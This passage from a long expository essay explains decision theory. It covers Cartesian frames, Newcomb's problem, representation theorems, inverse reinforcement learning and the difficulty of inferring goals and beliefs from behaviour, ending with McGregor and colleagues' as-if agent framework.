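So, for every utility function on the worlds and every probability distribution on D's columns, D's agent can achieve any expected utility that C's agent can, and D's best option is worth at least as much as C's. This gives a clear meaning to the claim that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

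However, the result compares the agents only when C's agent has the beliefs carried back from D. Suppose the door that opens if two people turn their keys has a utility of 1 when open and 0 when closed. A morphism goes from this frame to the smaller one in which the door stays closed. It sends the smaller frame's only column back to "other key not turned", so the agent in the larger frame becomes certain that the other person will not turn their key. Both frames then have an expected utility of 0. But an agent who gives the other person a 70 per cent chance of turning their key expects 0.7 from turning her own, which is more than she could get in the smaller frame. No probability on the smaller frame carries back to this belief, so the result doesn't apply to her.

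Moving probabilities from C to D is harder. If h sends several of D's columns to the same column of C, we have to choose how to divide that column's probability among them. If h sends none of D's columns to a given column of C, D has no column to receive that column's probability.

### Merging worlds that differ in value

A modeller who merges only worlds with the same utility can assign that utility to the merged world without changing any option's expected utility, as in the snack example.

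Now suppose the agent values an orange at 1, chocolate at 3 and an apple at 4:

| | only oranges (0.4) | only apples (0.1) | oranges and chocolate (0.1) | apples and chocolate (0.4) | expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| don't ask | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

She should not ask, because chocolate is mostly available when apples are too, and she prefers apples to chocolate. Now suppose the modeller merges apples and oranges into "fruit". Apples and oranges are equally likely overall, so 2.5 seems a fair value for "fruit". The coarse frame has two columns, "only fruit" and "fruit and chocolate", each with a probability of 0.5. Asking is now worth 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.75 and not asking is worth 2.5, so in this frame she should ask.

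The mistake was to give "fruit" a fixed value. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, sets out an axiom of Richard Jeffrey's that explains why. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. If the agent asks for chocolate and gets fruit, it is an orange with probability 0.8, so fruit is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. If she doesn't ask, fruit is worth 2.5. Using the matching value for each option gives the correct expected utilities, but then the value of a world depends on which option led to it.

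Coarsening is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of options only if utility is constant within each merged group. For example, if two merged worlds differ in utility, a frame could have one column and two rows, one leading to each world. The agent prefers one row before the merger and is indifferent between them afterwards. In other frames, the ranking may stay the same even though utility varies within a group.

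This gives a sufficient condition for avoiding Savage's problem of small worlds, but the condition is demanding because people usually care about some of the details they leave out. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, studies a related problem, in which a person becomes aware of finer outcomes or new states. If her preferences meet six axioms, three rules govern how her utilities and probabilities change. Under one of these rules, certain utilities may change only in their zero point and unit.

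### A team that is certain and members who are not

Ann and Ben each choose left or right without communicating, and win if their choices match. The team's frame has four options and a single column, since nothing outside the team affects whether they win. That column must have probability 1, so the team is certain to win if it picks "both left" or "both right".

Ann's frame looks different:

| | Ben goes left | Ben goes right |
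|---|---|---|
| Ann goes left | win | lose |
| Ann goes right | lose | win |

She needs a probability for each of Ben's choices, which the team's frame doesn't contain. If she thinks he is equally likely to go either way, she has an even chance of winning whatever she does. If she is 90 per cent confident that he will go left, she can expect to win nine times in ten. Both beliefs are compatible with the team's certainty.

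What Ben does is part of the team's option but part of Ann's environment. A team can deliberate without assigning probabilities to its own options, as Savage's theory allows, but its members need probabilities for what the others will do. The morphisms from Ann's frame to the team's don't supply these. Each morphism gives Ann a belief that makes her certain what Ben will do. A less certain belief is a mixture of these, and the modeller has to supply the weights. An agent who only makes a commitment can keep her old probabilities, because she faces the same columns as before.

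The gap can make the team lose. Suppose Ann is 60 per cent confident that Ben will go left, and Ben is 60 per cent confident that Ann will go right. Each maximises expected utility, so Ann goes left, Ben goes right and they lose. They share the team's utility function and neither has made an error in reasoning, yet the team has picked one of its two worst options. Rational individuals can therefore form an irrational group even when they all have the group's values.

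### Newcomb's problem

So far, each column has had the same probability whichever option the agent takes. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick presented in 1969, puts pressure on this assumption, because the predictor has filled the closed box only if she expected the agent to take nothing else:

| | closed box full | closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| take only the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
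| take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists follow Jeffrey's rule and let the probability of a column depend on the row. This rule favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Causal decision theorists use the same probability in both rows because the choice cannot change what is already in the box, so they recommend taking both boxes.

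The usual rules for drawing up a decision matrix don't settle which method to use. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the states in an adequate matrix must be independent of the acts. If the agent's confidence in each state stays the same whichever act she supposes she performs, both methods give the same answer, as they did for the umbrella. In Newcomb's problem, the content of the box is causally independent of the choice, but the choice is evidence about the content.

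The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same distinction with two players who are psychological twins and must each decide whether to cooperate. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other will too, but doesn't cause it. In the entry's terms, cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", and causal decision theorists want expected utility to measure efficacy.

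Philosophers still disagree about which method is right. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (Stanford dissertation, 1984) defends taking both boxes and concludes that the problem is a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory. Defenders of taking one box reply that people who take one usually leave with far more money. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support the causal theory but that Arif Ahmed's examples support the evidential one, so neither theory handles every case. He proposes judging an option by the probability that it leads to a good outcome in worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect.

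Letting probabilities depend on the row also creates a problem within the theory of frames, where duplicate rows count as one option. Suppose the agent can take the closed box with either hand, and the possible worlds record only the money she ends up with. The rows for the two hands are then duplicates. But if the predictor is better at anticipating left-handed grabs, the box might be full with probability 0.9 given the left hand and 0.5 given the right. The rows would then have expected utilities of 900,000 and 500,000, so merging them would no longer be safe. With a fixed probability for each column, duplicates always have the same expected utility.

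A frame offers another way to represent the predictor, because a column can specify what would happen under each option:

| | full regardless | empty regardless | prediction right | prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take only the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Each column now has a single probability again. Taking one box is better exactly when the probability of "prediction right" exceeds that of "prediction wrong" by more than 0.001. If these two columns have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the expected utilities are 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, the same as under Jeffrey's rule. If all the probability is on the first two columns, taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, by 1,000. A causal decision theorist would choose the second assignment because the money is already in place. An evidential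 theorist can agree with her about that and still recommend taking one box, but only by returning to probabilities that depend on the row, so adding numbers to the frame makes their disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it.

### Armstrong's generalised models

Stuart Armstrong's talk *“Generalised” models* presents a framework that includes probabilities from the start. Armstrong designed it to study what happens when one model of the world replaces another, as when physicists move from the ideal gas laws to a more accurate theory. He calls this model splintering, and his main concern is how moral concepts and goals should carry over to the new model.

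A generalised model consists of features, environments and a distribution Q. A feature is a name with a set of possible values, such as "temperature" with the positive numbers. An environment is a combination of feature values that the model allows. Q assigns probabilities to sets of environments, though some sets may have no probability, and the probabilities need not add up to 1. The model has no separate component for a utility function.

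To translate a Cartesian frame, Armstrong uses the agent's option, the environment state and the resulting world as features. For each option and state, Q assigns a non-zero weight to the world they produce and zero to all others. The weights are otherwise unconstrained, so many generalised models correspond to one frame. Because Q also assigns weight to the agent's options, it can represent the evidence that a choice provides about a predictor. But this means the agent has probabilities for its own acts, which Savage's approach avoids.

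A morphism between generalised models is a relation that says which environments of one are compatible with which environments of the other. Any set of environments must be no more probable than the set of all environments compatible with it in the other model. Morphisms of this kind work well for refining or coarsening a description.

The translation does not cover every morphism between frames, although Armstrong concludes that it covers all frames and all morphisms. The driver who discovers a country road is a counterexample. The translation of her new frame must give positive weight to the cells for the country road, but no environment in the old model is compatible with those cells, so the condition on morphisms limits their weight to zero. This ordinary case of gaining an option therefore has a morphism between the Cartesian frames but none between the corresponding generalised models.

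Learning from evidence is also a problem for the framework. In a later post, *Generalised models*, Armstrong represents a Bayesian update as a restriction to the environments in which a feature has the observed value. This restriction fails all the consistency conditions he considers there, and he has to define updates separately. In the talk, Armstrong lists a related shortcoming, which is that the framework has no integrated way to represent an improvement in Q when the features and environments stay the same.

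*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique by a category theorist, traces these difficulties to the choice of morphisms. A relation classes two environments as compatible or not, but the models contain probabilities, so a compatible pair may still be very unlikely. It proposes replacing the relation with a joint distribution over the features of both models, from which one could recover each model's own distribution. This would remove the mismatch, but the modeller would have to supply more numbers, as with Ann's beliefs about Ben, because two distributions do not determine a joint one. The critic was certain that nobody had yet identified the right class of morphisms.

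### Probabilities in finite factored sets

Garrabrant's own later framework also includes probabilities. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts from a finite set of worlds and a collection of factors. Each factor divides the worlds into groups, and choosing one group from every factor picks out exactly one world. For example, the four umbrella worlds have the factors "umbrella or not" and "rain or sun". The factors must be independent under any probability distribution used, so the probability of ur is the probability of having an umbrella multiplied by the probability of rain.

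Two variables are orthogonal if no factor affects both. Garrabrant proves that they are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every distribution the factors allow, and extends the result to independence given a third variable. One variable comes before another in time if the factors that affect it are some, but not all, of the factors that affect the other. Someone with data about probabilities can use Garrabrant's results to infer this order.

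In Newcomb's problem, the result depends heavily on which variables are used as factors. If the factors are the agent's choice and the content of the closed box, the two must be independent, which rules out a reliable predictor. Suppose instead that the factors are the content of the box and whether the prediction is correct. If the box is full with probability 0.5 and the prediction is correct with probability 0.9, then the box is full with probability 0.9 given that the agent takes only that box. The content then comes before the choice, because the content is itself a factor and the choice depends on both factors. Using the choice and the correctness of the prediction as factors reverses this order. The framework can therefore represent the predictor's accuracy and link it to a claim about whether the content or the choice comes first, but it has no utilities, and it assigns a probability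 to the agent's choice without providing a rule for how the agent should choose.

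## How far choices determine beliefs and goals

In the previous section, the modeller supplied the probabilities and utilities. Decision theorists have long tried to infer them from the agent's preferences instead. Their main tool is the representation theorem, which shows that any ranking of options that satisfies certain consistency conditions, called axioms, matches a ranking by expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. If several sets fit the same ranking, an observer needs more than the agent's preferences to choose between them.

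### Lotteries, acts and propositions

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known of these theorems in 1944. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have stated probabilities. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences do not run in a circle.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
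- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better.

Suppose an observer sets the walker's utility at 0 for being wet and 10 for being dry and free. To place "dry but encumbered" on this scale, the observer looks for a lottery between those two outcomes that the walker likes exactly as much as being dry but encumbered. If that lottery gives an even chance of each, being dry but encumbered is worth 5, as in the first umbrella example. If it gives a three-in-four chance of being dry and free, being dry but encumbered is worth 7.5. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The observer learns nothing about the walker's beliefs from this method, because the lotteries' probabilities are given.

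The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences would pay to trade one thing for another until she was back where she started, with less money. Independence is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Maurice Allais's counterexample with 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But if the prize on those 66 tickets is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch and prefer 33 chances of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400. The change was the same for both options, so the switch violates independence, and no utility function fits both choices.

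Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem shows how to derive both beliefs and utilities from preferences. His agent ranks acts, which are functions from states to outcomes, without being given any probabilities. If the walker would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it is sunny, she counts as thinking rain more likely. If her preferences satisfy six axioms, they determine a single probability function and utilities that are unique except for their zero point and unit.

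Savage's result requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that gives the walker a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. A Cartesian frame would have no row for this act, because she cannot perform it. Later theorists have weakened this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 while assuming only two acts whose outcomes don't depend on the state.

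Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids impossible acts by ranking propositions, such as "it rains" and "I take the umbrella". Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem, assuming completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity. He also assumed that "A or B" ranks between A and B when the two are incompatible, that the agent compares equally likely propositions consistently, and that the propositions can be endlessly divided into more specific ones.

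The resulting probabilities and utilities are less unique than Savage's. Suppose a person thinks rain and sun equally likely and gives them utilities of −1 and 1, so that "rain or sun" has a utility of 0. The same ranking results if rain has a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −2, while sun has a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 2/3. In general, if every utility is above −2, replacing the probability P(X) of every proposition X with P(X) × (1 + u(X)/2), and its utility u(X) with u(X) / (1 + u(X)/2), leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking therefore does not even determine whether she thinks sun more likely than rain. Her probabilities are unique only if her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

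### Two readings of the umbrella

Savage's uniqueness result also depends on an easily missed assumption. The table gives two ways to interpret a walker's preference for taking her umbrella over leaving it. The utilities differ from those in earlier examples because carrying an umbrella now bothers her only in the sun.

| | Reading 1: rain (0.5) | Reading 1: sun (0.5) | Expected utility | Reading 2: rain (0.1) | Reading 2: sun (0.9) | Expected utility |
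|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take umbrella | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −10/9 | −1 |
| leave umbrella | −10 | 0 | −5 | −50 | 0 | −5 |

The second reading divides the probability of rain by 5 and multiplies the utilities in the rain column by 5. It multiplies the probability of sun by 9/5 and the utilities in the sun column by 5/9. Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, so every act has the same expected utility on both readings, including acts she could never perform.

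Watching her respond to evidence doesn't distinguish the two readings either. Suppose she sees a dark sky, which is more common before rain. By Bayes's rule, her probability of rain rises to about 0.73 on the first reading and 0.23 on the second. Each option's score now differs between the readings, but by the same factor for both options, so both readings still predict the same choice.

Savage excludes the second reading by giving each outcome the same utility in every state. We can call the three outcomes "no trouble", "nuisance" and "soaking". On the first reading, a soaking is worth −10 whether it comes from rain or from a garden hose on a sunny day, while on the second it is worth −50 in rain and about −5.6 in sun. Utilities that vary with the state in this way are called state-dependent.

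One of Savage's axioms, state neutrality, is meant to deal with this. It requires that learning the state never changes the agent's ranking of outcomes. But the walker satisfies the axiom on either reading, because in both states she ranks a soaking below a nuisance and a nuisance below no trouble. Only the further assumption that her utilities, as well as her ranking, are the same in both states rules out the second reading. Critics such as the economist Edi Karni call this assumption a convention, because no preference among acts could show it to be false. It is a poor convention when the state affects how much someone can enjoy an outcome, as a broken leg affects the value of a skiing holiday.

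An observer could separate the readings by changing her beliefs directly. On the first reading, if she came to accept that the chance of rain was one in ten, she would leave the umbrella behind, because leaving it has an expected utility of −1 and taking it has −1.8. On the second reading, she would still take it. But this test works only if the observer knows that she accepts the stated chance. Dennett acknowledged this circle of beliefs and desires. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts from a system's behaviour rather than its preferences for the same reason.

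### Zynda's argument

Even a unique probability function might not describe anything in the agent's mind. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the preferences in these theorems are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Only the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility rules such beliefs out.

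For example, let b = 9P + 1 measure confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. On the first reading of the umbrella case, rain and sun each get 5.5. These add up to 11, but "rain or sun" gets only 10, so b is not a probability function, even after rescaling the maximum to 1. Now suppose the walker ranks options by the sum of (b − 1) × u. Taking the umbrella scores −9 and leaving it scores −45, each nine times its original expected utility. Her preferences are the same as before, so we cannot tell from them whether she has probabilities or b-values.

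One reply is that this only changes the units, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory*, a draft paper that builds on Zynda's example, asks when two such representations are different psychological models and when they are the same model in different notation. The reply seems right for b-values, since anyone can convert them back into probabilities and the new decision rule exactly cancels the change. It fails for the two readings of the umbrella, which differ on whether the walker expects rain.

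Another reply, in the notes of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appeals to inference to the best explanation. If someone's preferences fit expected utility, the simplest explanation may be that her beliefs and desires really have this form. But the Allais choices show that many people's preferences do not fit it, and for those people the theorems provide no numbers.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject defining beliefs and utilities by representation theorems. Such definitions can go wrong when someone is indifferent between all outcomes. She has no reason to stake a prize on one event over another, so by Savage's definition she cannot think rain more likely than sun, yet she could surely read a forecast of rain and believe it. It is safer to treat preferences as evidence about beliefs and combine them with other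 evidence, such as what a person says.

### Learning goals from behaviour

The theorems also assume a complete ranking, which no observer has. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts from observed behaviour instead. The observer usually knows the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states, and looks for a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal or nearly optimal.

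*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and a branch of econometrics that independently developed similar mathematics. Economists want to predict how people will respond to new policies. One group estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax. Engineers want machines to carry out tasks as people would like. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

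Real choices vary even when the observed situation is the same, so most models in both fields use a formula called softmax:

probability of action a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ), summed over all actions a′.

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after choosing a, and σ measures how noisy its choices are. If taking the umbrella has a Q-value of −1, leaving it has a Q-value of −5, and σ is 2, the walker takes the umbrella 88 per cent of the time. An observer who knows this frequency can work out only that the gap between the two Q-values is twice σ, because doubling both the rewards and σ would leave her behaviour unchanged.

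The two fields also interpret the noise differently. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economic models a person always picks her best option, but responds to factors the observer can't see. In inverse reinforcement learning, the same formula usually comes from adding a preference for varied behaviour to the reward. In the economic models, the walker who left her umbrella at home might have had a bag to carry, while in inverse reinforcement learning she might have been varying her behaviour.

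A larger ambiguity appears when the agent acts over several steps. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and let β be the factor by which the agent discounts reward for each step of delay. Adding β × (the expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward never changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose someone stops at a café on her way to work, Φ is 3 at the café and 0 elsewhere, and β is 0.9. The added term gives her 2.7 for going to the café and takes away 3 when she leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 2.7 when she decides whether to go, and the two cancel. Someone who likes arriving at the café and dislikes leaving it by these amounts therefore behaves just like someone who doesn't care about it.

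According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II (2026)*, behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to this kind of change, called potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* extends the result to more general state and action spaces, where behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for events with zero probability.

The ambiguity can matter when the world changes. Suppose the model attaches the extra 2.7 to the action of setting off towards the café, and a diversion now sends everyone who sets off that way straight to the office. The agent still gets the bonus but never reaches the café, so it avoids the loss on leaving. The two reward functions can therefore predict different choices.

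### Separating goals from planning errors

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from some noise. But people forget things, plan badly and hold false beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how rational the agent is.

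They represent an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so the observer could learn nothing more by watching for longer.

For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes them compatible. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward function and always output π. If the walker always takes her umbrella, all these pairs fit:

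- She wants to stay dry, and plans sensibly.
- She wants nothing, and takes the umbrella regardless.
- She wants only to carry out the act of taking it, and does what she wants.
- She wants to avoid that act, and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants to get wet, and plans exactly as a sensible person would if she wanted to stay dry.

Most people would pick the first explanation because the others seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore test whether favoring simpler explanations would lead to the same choice. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

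Two short instructions turn the simplest pair of planner and reward function compatible with the walker's policy into any of the second, third and fourth explanations. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. The second builds the explanation from that policy. For the third explanation, for example, it assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. The programs for these degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.

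The fifth explanation comes from the first by reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back. This also takes only a short instruction, so a goal and its opposite are always about equally simple. The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. A language could give the sensible pair a one-character name, but its designer would have to decide in advance which pair is sensible.

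Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pairs people find reasonable are much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable planner would have to get such details right. They argue that although the policy already contains these details, it doesn't show that they are errors, and that judgements about what counts as an error vary between cultures and even within one person. They don't prove the conjecture, but the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

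A machine that infers someone's goals and then acts on them could serve those goals badly. If any reward function is possible, then whatever the machine does, it falls short of the best policy under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Yet people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a likely goal and as approximately rational behaviour.

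The proof assumes an observer who sees only behaviour, and it defines a planner as only a function from goals to policies. A walker who imagines getting wet and one who follows a fixed habit could behave identically but differ in ways that a brain scan would detect. The proof leaves open how far such evidence could replace normative assumptions.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Much recent work makes the problem solvable by fixing some of the unknowns in advance. Economists often set the reward for one action, such as leaving the umbrella at home, to zero in every state, which removes the freedom to add a potential. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions (2025)* uses a normalisation to select one reward function from all those that potential shaping allows, then estimates it with standard statistical methods. But if people do not choose as the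 softmax model assumes, the procedure still returns a single reward function, which may not be their real one. A good fit does not rule this out, because the model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance.

Other approaches restrict the reward, for example by requiring it to depend only on the state, not the action. This is plausible for a walker who cares about being dry, but not for one who dislikes carrying things.

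Assumptions about beliefs are just as important. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice (2026)*, a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that if a model leaves out relevant facts, the reward it learns can partly reflect the traveller's beliefs or constraints. A driver who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is closed will seem to dislike the road. Economists often assume that beliefs match the true frequencies. If it rains on half of all such days, this assumption selects the first reading of the umbrella. But if the walker actually thinks the probability of rain is 0.1, the method will attribute the wrong belief to her and so infer the wrong utilities from her choice.

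One can also assume the goal and estimate the errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning (2025)* does this in a driving task where drivers try to reach a destination without hitting cones or parked cars, but may not attend to everything on the road. For comparison, it fits a standard model that assumes unlimited attention and can include a bonus for driving over ice. Under that model, driving over ice because one overlooked it can be mistaken for liking ice, and inattention is the better explanation only because the goal is assumed.

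*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour (2025)* leaves the agent's world-model partly undetermined and examines which actions remain possible in new situations. Levine notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a goal and a world-model, though the world-model can be recoverable if the utility function is known. McGregor and colleagues fix neither the beliefs nor the goal in advance, and accept every combination of the two that makes all of a system's behaviour optimal.

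## Reading behaviour as the best pursuit of a goal

McGregor and colleagues ask when a system behaves as if it had beliefs and a goal. McGregor's approach starts from a formal theory of rationality, such as expected utility theory. A system is an "as-if" agent relative to that theory if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions the theory recommends for some beliefs and goals. This avoids the question of whether the system really has beliefs and goals, which people have long disagreed about even for simple devices. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence counts a thermostat as an agent, while the philosopher Fred Dretske denied that it is one. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of as-if interpretation to any agent that can perform a regulation task, as a thermostat does.

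### Why an observer would need beliefs

In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) argue that an observer who knew only physics would have reason to invent something like goals and beliefs. They imagine a scientist with no concept of a mind studying a small blob. In each trial, a ball rolls down a slope and drops through one of two chutes within five seconds. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob ends up directly under that chute in that time. It never exceeds a certain speed.

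The scientist wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. She knows nothing about its insides, but she knows where it will probably be at the end, two seconds later. If the blob is too slow to cross the floor in those two seconds, it must already be on the same side as the chute. She has predicted an earlier event from a later one, much as people do when they explain an action by its goal.

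This reasoning goes wrong when the system lacks information. In a well-known test for children, a doll named Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to another box. An observer who considers only Sally's goal will expect her to go straight to the marble. One who also considers what could have affected Sally will expect her to go to the original box, because that would get her the marble if Anne had not moved it. McGregor and Chrisley suggest that this imagined situation plays the role of a belief. An observer should expect an agent to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true.

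### Behaviour as a transducer

To make this idea precise, McGregor and colleagues first need a description of behaviour that makes no reference to anything inside the system. They use an object called a transducer. It has two parts:

- a probability distribution over the system's next output
- a rule that gives, for each input the system might receive and each output it might produce, another transducer describing its behaviour from then on

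Suppose the walker takes her umbrella whenever it rained the day before. Two transducers, Take and Leave, describe her. Take outputs "take the umbrella" with probability 1, and Leave outputs "leave it" with probability 1. Each becomes Take after a rainy day and Leave after a sunny day.

The definition is circular, because it defines a transducer in terms of other transducers. It works by coinduction, which defines endless objects by what we can get out of them. Induction wouldn't work here, because it builds things up from a base case, such as zero, in finitely many steps, and a transducer never stops producing outputs. Each time we apply the definition, we get a complete probability distribution before we have to look at the next transducer. Applying it five times gives the probability of every series of five outputs for any series of inputs, and the same is true for any other number. Two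 transducers that agree on all finite series are the same transducer, so nothing is left undefined.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that transducers are equivalent to a more familiar object, a set of probabilities for output sequences given input sequences, in which no output depends on later inputs. They could have obtained all their results without coinduction, but they prefer it because it follows a system step by step.

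Moving from one transducer to the next amounts to applying Bayes's rule. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a walker always takes her umbrella or never does. At first, her transducer gives each output a probability of 0.5. Once she has taken the umbrella, her new transducer gives "take" a probability of 1, because taking it reveals how the coin landed.

A policy is a transducer that takes in observations and outputs actions. The framework assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the system would do after observations it never receives. Any remaining ambiguity is therefore not due to a lack of behavioural data.

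### Belief and goal in a single object

The attributed beliefs and goal take the form of a second transducer, called a teleo-environment. At each step it takes the system's action as input and outputs an observation, which the system receives, and a signal, either "success" or "nothing", which the system does not receive. The attributed goal is to bring about success at least once. "Nothing" means only that success did not occur on that step.

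A teleo-environment is a permissible attribution for a policy if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success in that environment. A system with this policy then behaves like an ideally rational agent that believes it is in that environment and wants the success signal to occur.

A walker takes her umbrella exactly when the sky is dark. The table shows two teleo-environments in which the sky is dark 60 per cent of the time.

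| | Sensible walker | Perverse walker |
|---|---|---|
| chance of rain after a dark sky | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| chance of rain after a clear sky | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| success | umbrella in rain, or none in sun | umbrella in sun, or none in rain |
| success if she takes it only under a dark sky | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| success if she always takes it | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| success if she never takes it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| success if she takes it only under a clear sky | 0.24 | 0.24 |

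Her policy is best in both columns, so both attributions are permissible. The perverse walker wants the wrong equipment but is also wrong about what clouds mean, so the same policy is best for her.

If dark skies really tend to bring rain, as in the left-hand column, the perverse walker would achieve her goal only 24 per cent of the time. This doesn't count against the attribution, because the framework never compares the attributed environment with the real one. By contrast, researchers working on the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory associated with Karl Friston, usually look for a single privileged belief state that relates to the system's actual or typical environment.

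The table also shows why McGregor and colleagues treat belief and goal as one object. The success signal is part of the environment's behaviour, so changing the goal means changing the environment. Unlike in most inverse reinforcement learning, the observer has to infer the belief and the goal together.

For a single decision with bounded utilities, replacing utilities with chances of success doesn't change how the options rank. In the original umbrella table, utilities of 0, 5 and 10 become success probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Taking the umbrella then succeeds with probability 0.5 and leaving it with probability 0.4, so she should still take it. Over several steps the two approaches differ, because rewards add up but a second success adds nothing.

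The probability S of at least one success satisfies a simple equation:

S = P(success on this step) + P(no success on this step) × S(later steps),

where S(later steps) is the average over what might happen on this step, given no success. This equation looks like another circular definition, but it does not determine S. Setting S to 1 everywhere would satisfy it too, even in an environment where success never occurs. McGregor and colleagues therefore define S by adding up the probabilities that the first success comes on step one, step two and so on. The equation is still true of the result, and it explains how attributed beliefs have to change.

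### Updating as if success had not happened

McGregor and colleagues show that when an attribution fits a system now, updating the attributed beliefs on the latest action and observation, as in a POMDP, may not produce an attribution that fits one step later. In their example, an agent succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and then enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y. In X, action A brings another success, while in Y, only action B brings success. The agent cannot tell X from Y.

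| | in X, after a success (0.9) | in Y, after no success (0.1) | success on the second step | at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| action A | succeeds again | fails | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| action B | no further success | succeeds | 0.1 | 1 |

Ordinary updating leaves the agent 90 per cent confident that it is in X, which favours A. But A brings success only if the agent has already succeeded, so choosing A leaves the total probability of success at 0.9. Choosing B raises it to 1. Updating favours B only if the agent conditions on not having succeeded so far. It is then certain that it is in Y, where B is best.

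McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. "Filtering" is the usual term for updating beliefs about something that changes over time, and this kind is "value-laden" because the update depends on the goal. The agent never observes whether it has succeeded, though in the example it probably has.

If a teleo-environment is a permissible attribution for a policy, then updating it in this way always gives a permissible attribution for the policy's next stage. The proof uses the equation for S, in which later steps count only if there has been no success yet. If another continuation did better in that case, one could follow the original policy up to this point and then switch, which would raise the overall probability of success. No such continuation exists, because the original policy was already optimal.

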